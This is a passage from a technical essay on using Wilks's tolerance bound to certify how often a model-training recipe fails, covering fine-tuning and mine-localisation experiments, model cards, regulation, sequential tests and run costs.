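| its average minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
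| at most 10% of its runs fail | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 10% (recipe card) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

For the last column, they randomly split each recipe's 59 runs into 29 for the decision and 30 held-out runs, and repeated this 1,000 times per recipe. More than 10% of the held-out runs failed in almost half of the passes based on a recipe's average, compared with 0.6% of the passes based on the recipe card.

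The 48% is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good average as permission to retrain. The 0.6% is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on which recipes were in the experiment. With only 29 runs, the card allows no failures, so a pass can be wrong only if the recipe has at least four failures and they all land in the held-out half. That happens in about 6% of splits for a recipe with four failures in 59 runs, almost never for a recipe with 12, and never for a recipe with none. Only three of the 36 recipes had three to five failures, so there were few opportunities for a wrong pass. A collection with many borderline recipes would have produced more wrong passes. Whatever the mix of recipes, the method guarantees that a recipe with a failure probability above 10% passes no more than 10% of the time.

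The clearest example of a misleading average is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 2,000 examples. Most of its runs score about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fall below 0.70, several of them close to guessing. The average is 0.884, a score that almost no run gets. The median would be even more reassuring, because most runs are good. Another recipe has nearly the same average, 0.90, but no failures in 59 runs. The upper bound on the RoBERTa recipe's failure probability is 28.6%, so its card is marked "not established".

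The first three rules also don't become stricter with few runs. In the table, 27 recipes pass on the average of five runs, and 27 pass on the average of 59.

Subtracting two standard deviations from the average worked fairly well in the held-out test, but this rule gets more lenient with fewer runs. Eleven recipes pass it on 59 runs and 16 pass on five, because a small sample often contains no collapsed run, and then the standard deviation is tiny. For example, in about 32% of five-run samples of the RoBERTa recipe, every run succeeds. The held-out test based its decisions on 29 runs, so its result doesn't support using the rule with five.

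Even with unlimited runs, this rule can pass a recipe that fails too often. Suppose that 85% of a recipe's runs score 0.97 and 15% score 0.67. The average is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.107. The average minus two standard deviations is 0.711, so the recipe passes even though 15% of its runs are below the bar. This couldn't happen if the scores were normally distributed, but the distributions in the experiment were often far from normal.

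Checking whether at most 10% of the observed runs failed comes closer to the right question, but it treats zero failures in five runs as a failure rate of zero, so 19 recipes pass on five runs. The card has the opposite drawback, because some acceptable recipes don't pass. A recipe that truly fails 5% of the time would pass the 59-run test only about 43% of the time.

### The verdict depends on the bar

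All the numbers above depend on the bar of 0.70. When trained on 500 examples, RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, had no failures in 59 runs with a bar of 0.50, 24 with a bar of 0.55, and 46 with a bar of 0.70. With the 0.50 bar, its card would read "established", even though its median score of 0.58 is only slightly better than guessing. A clean record is therefore of little use unless the bar matches what the deployment needs.

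Counting failures at several bars can also show how badly runs failed. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, the largest of the nine models, to write answers instead of judging them. On average, 75% of its answers matched the reference exactly. Seven of the 59 runs scored below 70%. Six of these were mediocre, scoring at least 50%, but one collapsed to below 30%. The count at 70% doesn't distinguish between them, so a buyer who only minds a collapse can use the count at 50%.

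The failure rate also depends on the rest of the recipe. With one set of fine-tuning choices, 21% of Mistral-7B runs failed. With larger adapters (the small added weights that this kind of fine-tuning trains), a lower learning rate, longer training and a different prompt, 2% failed. Choi and colleagues changed all of these together, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. It does show that a failure rate describes a base model trained with a particular recipe, not the base model alone.

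### A clean record that did not carry over

Many people take a published training procedure and apply it to their own data. To imitate this, Choi and colleagues moved four recipes from questions to two related tasks, detecting made-up statements in dialogues and in summaries. They kept the same optimizer settings and bar, and ran each new recipe 29 times.

| Model | Failures on questions | Failures on dialogues | Failures on summaries |
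|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

BERT-base never failed on questions but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. This doesn't contradict Wilks's bound, because the bound applies only to the recipe tested, and changing the data changes the recipe. But a customer could easily assume that the card for questions also covers dialogues.

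Two details make the comparison less striking. Training on the new tasks lasted 75 steps instead of 120, so the data weren't the only difference. The median BERT-base run on dialogues scored 0.68, just under the bar, so many of these 20 failures may be near misses on a harder task rather than collapses like those of RoBERTa-large.

Failures this frequent are also easy to discover. If 20 of 29 runs fail, three trial runs will all pass only about 3% of the time. Failures on the summaries are easier to miss. BERT-base failed there in 5 of 29 runs, and at that rate three trial runs would all pass 57% of the time, so a user who tried the procedure three times would often conclude that it works.

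### Locating a phone in a mine

The second study, *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026), comes from measurement science. Its models have to locate a person in an underground mine, where satellite navigation doesn't reach. Ore and other features of the rock slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field, and a smartphone can record these distortions as its owner walks. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to recognize stretches of tunnel from such recordings, made in an old silver mine and a former uranium mine.

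Their score is macro-averaged precision, which is how often the model is right when it names a given location, averaged over all locations. Higher scores are better, so the lowest of the 59 scores serves as a lower bound.

A deployed model comes from one training run, so Platte and colleagues trained each of eight configurations between 9 and 299 times, letting only chance vary between runs. They consider a configuration ready for use if the 5% quantile of its scores, the level that about 95% of runs exceed, is at least five or ten times what guessing would achieve. However, the quantile of the observed scores is only an estimate. They point out that with 58 or fewer runs, even the lowest observed score is not a distribution-free 95% lower bound on the true 5% quantile. They therefore require at least 59 runs for a guarded verdict, meaning one that allows for sampling error.

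Every configuration judged by repeated training had at least 71 runs, and all passed. The hardest test used recordings made 34 months after the training data, with a newer phone. Over 299 runs of one configuration, the lowest score was 0.381, against a requirement of 0.238. By Wilks's formula, 299 runs give 95% confidence that at least 99% of all runs would score no lower than that minimum, which is a stronger claim than the study needed. The requirement, ten times the chance level, is undemanding. In the silver mine, where the models distinguish 95 locations, it is a precision of only 10.5%.

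One configuration had the same problem as the RoBERTa recipe, but more severely. In 34 of its 77 runs, training collapsed and the model named the same location every time. The other 43 runs scored between 0.067 and 0.746. The average score was 0.325, far above chance on a standard test (p ≈ 10^−13), but the 5% quantile was 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the chance level.

This shows the problem with using averages more than it shows a need for 59 runs. When 44% of runs collapse, a sample of three will include at least one collapse 83% of the time. Plotting the scores of ten runs would have been enough to reject the configuration.

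In another configuration, failures were rare. Eight of its 282 runs, or 2.8%, scored about 0.70, while the rest scored near 0.94. The 5% quantile is 0.932, which doesn't reflect the weak runs because they make up less than 5% of the total. A sample of 59 runs would include at least one weak run about 82% of the time, and the developer would then report the sample minimum, about 0.70, as the lower bound. The other 18% of the time, the bound would be above 0.90. Both bounds are correct at 95% content, but they would give very different impressions of the same recipe.

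The weaker group also includes a model that had looked like a success. Before repeating any training, the researchers had tested 504 models on recordings by a person whose data they hadn't used for training, and this one scored highest, at 0.694. It turned out to be a weak run of its own configuration, scoring 0.702 on the same data as the repeats, whereas the main group scored about 0.98. On the recordings made 34 months later, the difference disappeared, and this model scored near the middle of its group. A run that fails one test may be ordinary on another, so the number of failures depends on the test as well as the training recipe.

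The records caused two problems that other developers could easily repeat. For one configuration, the log had 108 rows but only 71 different runs, because some appeared twice. Counting the duplicates would raise the content that the minimum seems to guarantee from 95.9% to 97.3% without any new evidence. For the uranium mine, the original run of one configuration scored 0.825, while its 78 repeats clustered tightly around 0.65. The logs didn't record the data split, so Platte and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first run was lucky or they had evaluated it on different data.

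Repeated training also measured only a small part of the uncertainty. On the later recordings, the middle half of the runs of a stable configuration lay within about 0.015 of each other. Resampling the 42 locations that were still accessible gave a 95% range from 0.33 to 0.48, which is about ten times as wide. The result therefore depended much more on which parts of the mine the researchers tested than on which run they tested. Reducing that uncertainty would have required more locations and more walks through the mine, not another 299 runs.

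### From task scores to safety

The formula is proven, and the arithmetic worked as expected in both studies. The more useful finding is that real training recipes often fail in ways that make the rule worthwhile. They collapse in a minority of runs, the average doesn't show this, and the frequency changes with the data and settings.

The studies could include so many runs because each run was short. Running a fine-tuning recipe 59 times took a total of a few minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, and training a mine model 59 times takes about 22 GPU-hours. Each fine-tuning recipe started from one fixed base model, so its failure count doesn't reflect variation between pretraining runs. No one has yet pretrained a language model 59 times and tested every copy for harmful behavior.

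The experiments measured how well detectors of made-up answers worked on labeled examples, where the correct verdict is known. This is relevant to safety because a detector that misses made-up answers can do harm, but showing that a chat model refuses dangerous requests would require a judge for the responses, attacks strong enough to be informative, and probably many more prompts per run. Choi and colleagues warn that readers could mistake "established" for a safety certificate, when it covers only one bar on one set of data. They also note that overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mainly on one group of people. They propose setting a bar for each group and counting a run as failed if it misses any of them. The same binomial calculation applies, since each run either passes or fails.

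Neither study looked for the worst model a recipe could produce. Roy and colleagues found in simulated optical hardware that the worst case in a random sample can be far less severe than the worst possible case.

### What publishers report and regulators require

Hardly anyone publishes the information that a recipe card would contain. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They chose the 100 most popular and picked 200 at random from the rest. Four of the 300 had no model card. None of the other cards reports how often training fails, and only three, all from the random group, give results from more than one run. Many of the cards are otherwise detailed. In the random group, 65% list the training settings and 73% report evaluation results.

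Publishers have little reason to disclose their failures, so Choi and colleagues expect buyers, regulators and the websites that host models to press them to do so. About half of the cards in the random group come from an automatic template, and a new section in that template would reach many publishers at once.

A dishonest publisher could still leave out bad runs, and no outsider can confirm that a card counts every run. But an auditor with access to the data and the recipe can repeat a few. Suppose a card gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the failure probability, and two of an auditor's five runs fail. If the bound were correct, five runs would produce two or more failures at most about 1.3% of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to doubt the card.

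Current rules don't require such a card. The US FDA's guidance on retrained medical devices doesn't require an estimate of how often new versions will miss their acceptance criteria, and Choi and colleagues suggest adding one, made in advance.

The European Union's AI Act goes a little further toward describing a system over time. According to the European Commission's summary page *Article 15*, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must state its accuracy and the metrics used. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires such systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the same site, the duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

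Choi and colleagues argue that when a provider keeps retraining a system, the stated accuracy should describe the training recipe, because one trained model can't represent the next. This is their interpretation, since the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy or explicitly require a failure rate. It also doesn't treat a retrained version as a substantial modification if the provider planned for retraining in the original conformity assessment. Platte and colleagues point to Article 9, which requires testing against defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. A 59-run test could supply such a threshold, though they leave open whether it would satisfy the law.

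## How should the test be planned, and can it need fewer runs?

The 59-run test limits how often a bad recipe passes, but before paying for the runs, a developer also needs to know how often a good recipe passes. A recipe that is only moderately good will often fail.

### The chance that a good recipe passes

A recipe that fails in 1% of its runs has a fifth of the failure rate that 95/95 allows. The chance that all 59 of its runs succeed is 0.99^59, or 55%, so it fails the test almost half the time. Good recipes are more likely to pass larger tests that allow some failures. The last three columns of the table give the chance of passing for recipes with different failure probabilities.

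| Runs | Failures allowed | Recipe fails in 0.5% of runs | Recipe fails in 1% | Recipe fails in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 63% |
| 181 | 4 | 99.8% | 96% | 70% |

A recipe that fails in exactly 5% of runs has just under a 5% chance of passing each test in the table, so the larger tests are no more lenient toward bad recipes. To have an 80% chance of passing the 59-run test, a recipe can fail in at most one run in 265. That is about a thirteenth of the 5% limit the test certifies, so one failure in 59 runs is weak evidence against a recipe.

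The same problem affects looser standards. Choi and colleagues use a 90/90 standard for their recipe cards. Under that standard, a recipe that fails in 1% of runs has an 80% chance of passing the 22-run test and a 98% chance of passing the 59-run test, which allows two failures. For a recipe that fails in 3% of runs, the chances are 51% and 74%. To raise the chance of passing to at least 80%, the developer needs 65 runs, with three failures allowed, for a recipe that fails 3% of the time, and 128 runs, with eight allowed, for one that fails 5% of the time.

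The developer has to guess the failure probability to choose among these plans. A few pilot runs can help, but they should not count toward the test if their results influenced its size. Otherwise the developer could choose the short test whenever the pilot runs happened to have no failures.

### Stopping early and adding runs

A developer can stop the test as soon as the recipe has failed too often to pass, because no later run can change the verdict. Rejecting a bad recipe therefore usually takes fewer runs than the full test. If a recipe fails in 20% of its runs, the 59-run test ends after five runs on average. The average is 19 runs at a failure rate of 5% and 45 at 1%.

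Adding runs after a failed test, by contrast, raises the chance of a false pass. If a recipe fails in exactly 5% of runs, one 59-run test passes it by mistake 4.8% of the time. If the developer repeats a failed test once with fresh runs, that chance rises to 9.5%.

Pooling the old runs with the new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer checks for no failures after 59 runs, at most one after 93 and at most two after 124, and stops at the first check the recipe passes. Each check alone would pass a recipe with a 5% failure rate just under 5% of the time, but together they pass it 9.3% of the time. If the developer kept adding runs and checking forever, this recipe would eventually pass.

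Choi and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted error among all the verdicts before the first run. The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the chances for each verdict. Two tests with 2.5% error each therefore keep the total within 5%, but each needs 72 clean runs instead of the 59 needed at 5%.

A plan that keeps the earlier runs is more efficient. The developer trains 72 models and passes the recipe if none fails. If exactly one fails, the developer trains 26 more and passes the recipe if none of those fails. If two or more of the first 72 fail, the recipe is rejected. For a recipe that fails 5% of the time, the chance of passing is

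0.95^72 + 72 × 0.05 × 0.95^97 = 4.98%.

The first term is the chance of passing immediately, and the second is the chance of passing after one failure. A recipe with a 1% failure rate passes about 76% of the time, as in the fixed 93-run test, but needs only 81 runs on average.

It is even possible to check after every run, with a rule that works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a balance of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each successful run and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and passes the recipe if the balance ever reaches 20. For a recipe that fails 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

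0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1,

so the balance doesn't grow on average. For a worse recipe it shrinks. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a balance has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The false-pass rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the developer looks or when the developer decides to stop.

This freedom requires more runs. A recipe needs 73 runs to pass with no failures, 113 with one failure, and 153 with two. A recipe that fails in 1% of runs will eventually pass, after about 122 runs on average. Wilks's test is the extreme version of the same bet. If the developer multiplies the balance by 1/0.95 after each success and by zero after a failure, it reaches 20 after 59 clean runs, but a single failure makes passing impossible.

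### Several safety scores

Most models have to meet more than one safety limit, for example one for complying with harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones. If the developer only wants to know how often a run meets all of them, 59 runs are still enough. A run counts as failed if it exceeds any limit, so each run has one result, and the binomial calculation is the same for any number of limits. Wallis (2006), in *Evaluating the probability that the outputs of a computer code*, derived the formula for reactor simulations in several ways, and it never depended on the number of criteria.

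More limits make the test harder to pass. If a recipe exceeds one limit in 0.5% of runs, it has a 74% chance of completing 59 runs without exceeding it. With five independent scores that each exceed their limits that often, the chance of 59 runs with no score over its limit falls to 23%.

Testing each score separately can give the wrong answer. Pál and Makai simulated 100 runs of a system with two correlated outputs. Each output left its permitted range once, so each passed the 95/95 criterion, which allows one failure in 100 runs. But the two violations happened in different runs, so two runs failed, which is too many to meet the criterion.

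The developer may instead want to publish a numerical upper bound for each score, so that customers can apply their own limits. The number of runs needed depends on what the developer promises about the bounds together. One option is to promise, with 95% confidence, that every bound covers 95% of its own score's values. The developer can guarantee this by dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the scores. The other option is to promise that at least 95% of runs stay within all the bounds at once. By the block argument described earlier, each additional score then leaves out one more block, so two scores need as many runs as a second-order bound.

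| Scores | One verdict on limits fixed in advance | Each bound covers 95% of its own scores | At least 95% of runs are within every bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 59 | 72 | 93 |
| 3 | 59 | 80 | 124 |
| 5 | 59 | 90 | 181 |

Nuclear engineers have disagreed about which kind of claim a safety analysis needs. Pál and Makai, on one side, argue that when outputs are related, separate bounds do not give enough information to declare a system safe. In their version of Wilks's formula for several outputs, the limits must jointly contain the required share of all runs. They developed their treatment of tolerance intervals with Attila Guba in *Statistical aspects of best estimate method* (Guba, Makai and Pál, 2003).

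By contrast, Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, start from regulations that set a separate criterion for each output. They calculate the confidence that the runs reach the required quantile of every output, which is the claim in the table's third column. Wallis later argued that joint coverage solves a different problem and, unless there is only one criterion, is unsuitable for estimating how often a system meets its criteria.

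The two sides disagree only about what numerical bounds should guarantee. For a verdict on fixed limits, both count the runs that meet every limit, so both need 59 clean ones. For numerical bounds, the joint claim is more useful to someone who depends on the whole model, because if two bounds each cover exactly 95% of their own scores, up to 10% of runs may exceed one or the other.

The number of runs needed also depends on how the scores are related. As Nutt and Wallis point out, two scores that always exceed their quantiles in the same runs behave like a single score, so 59 runs would be enough. Unrelated scores still need 93 runs for joint coverage. A developer will rarely know the relationship well enough before the test to plan for fewer than 93.

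### What the runs cost

Whether 59 runs are affordable depends almost entirely on which stage of training the developer has to repeat.

| Training | One run | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 7 seconds | under 7 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B (14.8 billion parameters) | 2.6 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model | 15,000 A100-hours | 885,000 A100-hours |

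The first two rows come from Choi and colleagues and include evaluation. Even a 99/99 test, which takes at least 459 runs, would need less than an hour for BERT-base and 20 hours for Qwen3-14B. Choi and colleagues compare this with the search for good settings that often precedes fine-tuning. The original BERT researchers recommended trying all 18 combinations of three settings, and for the larger BERT they also restarted training several times and kept the best run. A developer with enough compute for such a search can probably also do 22 or even 59 runs of the winning combination. The publisher of a recipe also has to run the test only once, and everyone who later uses the same recipe benefits.

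Pretraining runs are much harder to repeat. The ten seven-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). At 15,000 processor-hours per run, training 59 of them would occupy 1,000 A100 processors for about 37 days. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a widely used collection of research models, included only one run of each model because repeating them properly would be "ruinously expensive". It estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. At the same rate, 59 would have cost about $24 million.

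Today's largest models take far more computing to train than any of these. If a company uses most of its available computing for one pretraining run, it can't do 58 more to measure the variation.

### No method gets below 59 for free

Statisticians have developed several methods that give bounds from fewer runs, but all of them need an extra assumption. Without one, a useful 95/95 bound requires at least 59 runs.

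Suppose a method computes an upper bound on the 95% quantile of the error rate from only 20 runs. Nearly all runs of one recipe have an error rate close to 3%. A second recipe is the same, except that slightly more than 5% of its runs fail with an error rate of 60%. Its 95% quantile is therefore 60%, so a correct bound must be at least 60%. But 20 runs of the second recipe include no failed run 36% of the time, and those samples look just like samples from the first recipe. To be wrong in no more than 5% of all experiments on the second recipe, the method must report a bound of at least 60% for 86% of the samples with no failed run.

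The method must then do the same for the first recipe, whose runs never fail. The failed runs could have an error rate of 100%, so the method would usually have to report 100% for a perfectly good recipe. A shorter test can give a bound below 100% only by assuming that no such group of failed runs exists, or that the other scores would have shown some sign of it.

This second recipe is a good test for any method that promises to save runs. A heavy tail is another.

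### Assuming a normal distribution

If scores follow a normal distribution, the developer can use the average and standard deviation of all the runs instead of relying on the worst one. The upper bound is

U = average + k × standard deviation,

where k allows for the uncertainty in both estimates. For 95/95, k is 4.20 with five runs, 2.91 with ten and 2.40 with twenty. Ten runs with an average error rate of 3% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point would give a bound of about 4.5%.

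If slightly more than 5% of runs fail and score 60%, a sample of ten runs will include none of them about 60% of the time. The developer then reports about 4.5%, although the recipe's 95% quantile is 60%. The formula's true confidence is therefore only about 40%, the same as for the maximum of ten runs. A normality test is unlikely to help, because the scores of the good runs may really be normal.

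A heavy tail has a similar effect. When one of ten scores is much larger than the others, it dominates both the average and the standard deviation, and the bound is only about 2% above that score. As the tail gets heavier, such samples become more common, and the confidence again falls toward the 40% that the plain maximum gives.

More runs don't necessarily fix this. The Pareto distribution with exponent 3 has a finite average and standard deviation, but as runs are added, the normal bound for 99% content settles at 3.5, and 2.3% of runs score above that instead of the intended 1%. A developer with thousands of runs would report a precise bound that is too low.

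### Assuming that the tail thins out quickly

The Hanson–Koopmans method makes a weaker assumption. Kloppenborg (2021), in *Extended Hanson-Koopmans*, describes a version that engineers use to set minimum strengths for materials. It gives lower limits, so the direction has to be reversed for scores where higher is worse. The upper bound is then

U = worst score + (z − 1) × (worst score − jth-worst score).

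The method extrapolates above the observed scores by a multiple of the gap between two of them. Tables give j and z for each number of runs. For 90% content at 95% confidence, two runs have z = 35.2, so the bound lies above the worse score by about 34 times the gap between them. With ten runs, j is 6 and z is 2.14. With 28 runs, z is 1.01 and the bound is almost the maximum, which is consistent with Wilks's bound needing no extrapolation at 29 runs.

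The assumption is that the logarithm of the share of runs above a given score follows a straight line or curves downward as the score rises. This means the tail must thin out at least as steadily as that of an exponential distribution. The normal distribution and many others satisfy this condition, so the method is safer than the normal formula when the exact shape is unknown.

A heavy tail violates the assumption because it thins out more and more slowly. For two runs, the tabulated factor gives exactly 95% confidence if scores are exponential, but only 86% if they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. A separate group of failed runs also violates the assumption, because the share of runs above a given score stops falling in the gap between the groups. For a bound meant to cover 90% of runs, the case to check is a failed group with slightly more than 10% of runs. Ten runs miss this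 group 35% of the time, and the bound then depends only on the small differences between good runs' scores.

Kloppenborg checked the method on 10,000 simulated samples at each of eleven sample sizes. The limits were correct in at least 95% of samples, within simulation error, and in up to 98% of the smaller samples from a normal distribution. But all the samples came from a normal or a Weibull distribution, so the simulations don't show how the method performs with a heavy tail or a failed group.

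### Interpolating and calibrating

With 70 runs, the largest score is a 95% content bound with 97% confidence, and the second-largest is one with only 87% confidence. A developer who wants exactly 95% confidence can interpolate between the two scores. Interpolation removes some of the unnecessary caution when the number of runs falls between the standard sample sizes.

Interpolation doesn't reduce the minimum, however. With fewer than 59 runs, even the largest score gives a bound with less than 95% confidence, so the method has to extrapolate above it. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested a method that both interpolates and extrapolates. At 90% content and 90% confidence, Wilks's bound needs 22 runs. With fewer runs, the tested method's confidence fell below the 90% target. With 22 runs, its average bound for Pareto data was only slightly lower than Wilks's, at 9.26 compared with 9.42.

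Pourmohamad and colleagues propose a calibrated Bayesian method that uses more of the data. It assigns a plausibility to each possible value of the quantile, using a loss function that is smallest on average at the true quantile. It then takes a high value from the resulting distribution as the bound. A setting called the learning rate controls the width of that distribution. The method draws many new samples from the observed scores, as if they were the whole population, and adjusts the learning rate until the bounds computed from these samples cover the observed quantile as often as intended.

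In 1,000 simulated samples for each case, the method's confidence stayed between 89% and 91% for normal, gamma, Pareto and mixed distributions. For the Pareto data at 90% content, its average bound was 4.88, about half of Wilks's. Its confidence also stayed close to 90% in a test that went down to 15 runs. Calibration was needed, since the confidence of two Bayesian methods without it fell as low as 37% and 64% in some cases.

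So the method passes at least one heavy-tail test, but most of these simulations used as many runs as Wilks's bound requires. The method's guarantee holds only as the sample becomes large, and it assumes a smooth distribution with no gap at the quantile. The mixed distribution had a narrow and a wide component with the same center, so it contained outliers but no separate group of failures.

The 15-run version would not reach 90% confidence if a separate group of failed runs made up just over 10% of all runs. The sample would miss that group 21% of the time, and resampling the observed scores cannot produce a failure that isn't among them. In those cases, nothing in the sample indicates that the bound should be near the failed group, so the method's confidence would be at most about 79%. Even when the sample contains one failed run, a bound below that run's score can fall in the gap between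 the two groups and so be too low. The tighter bounds are useful when scores vary smoothly, but safety evaluators usually worry most about cases where they don't.

Fitting an extreme value distribution, discussed earlier, is no shortcut either, because it needs more runs than Wilks's bound.

### Repeating something cheaper

A developer can also keep the 59 runs and use less compute for each, most obviously by training smaller models with the same method. This gives a valid bound for the small models, but applying it to the large model requires an assumption about how failures change with size.

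If the developer assumes that the large model fails no more often than the small one, 59 clean small runs are enough. A more cautious developer might assume that the large model fails at most twice as often. The small runs would then have to show a failure probability of at most 2.5%, which takes 119 clean runs. These runs cannot show whether the factor is one, two or twenty.

The evidence gives little reason for confidence that small models can stand in for large ones. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the group of failed runs could be large at one model size and absent at another. Both outliers in the PolyPythias collection occurred at its largest model size. If the large model has a 5% group of failures that the small one lacks, no number of small runs will reveal it. If the large model's scores have a heavier tail, the worst small run will be a poor guide to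 how bad a large one can be. Small models are more useful for rejecting a training method early, since a failure at small scale is at least a reason to look for the same problem at full scale.

Another way is to repeat only post-training. This needs no assumption if the claim covers only models built on the same base model. Extending the claim to new base models requires assuming that the base run hardly affects the score, but Chang and colleagues found that the base run accounted for about a third of the variance in jailbreak rates between models.

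Both tests show what can go wrong when the developer extends the claim. As with the one-in-ten flaw described earlier, testing a single base would usually miss a flaw that affects 5% of base runs. If base runs have a heavy tail of bad scores, repeating post-training on one base measures the spread around that base's score, but not how bad the scores from other bases could be.

### Reporting what the runs support

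A developer who can do only a few runs doesn't need any of these assumptions to publish a valid bound. The maximum still covers some share of runs with 95% confidence, and the developer can report that share instead of a 95% share. The share is 69% with 8 runs, 82% with 15, 87% with 22 and 90% with 30.

A developer might report, "We trained eight models with fresh seeds, and the worst error rate was 3.4%. With 95% confidence, at least 69% of runs of this recipe have an error rate of 3.4% or lower." This sounds much weaker than a 95/95 bound calculated from the same eight runs with a formula that assumes a normal distribution, but it holds even if the scores have a heavy tail or some runs fail completely. A developer who has good reason to assume a particular distribution can publish the tighter bound alongside this one and state the assumption.

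The developer should also publish all the scores and settings, because independent runs of the same recipe can be pooled. If three teams agree in advance on a limit and on making 20 runs each, and all 60 runs stay within that limit, together they can make a 95/95 claim that 20 runs alone could not support.
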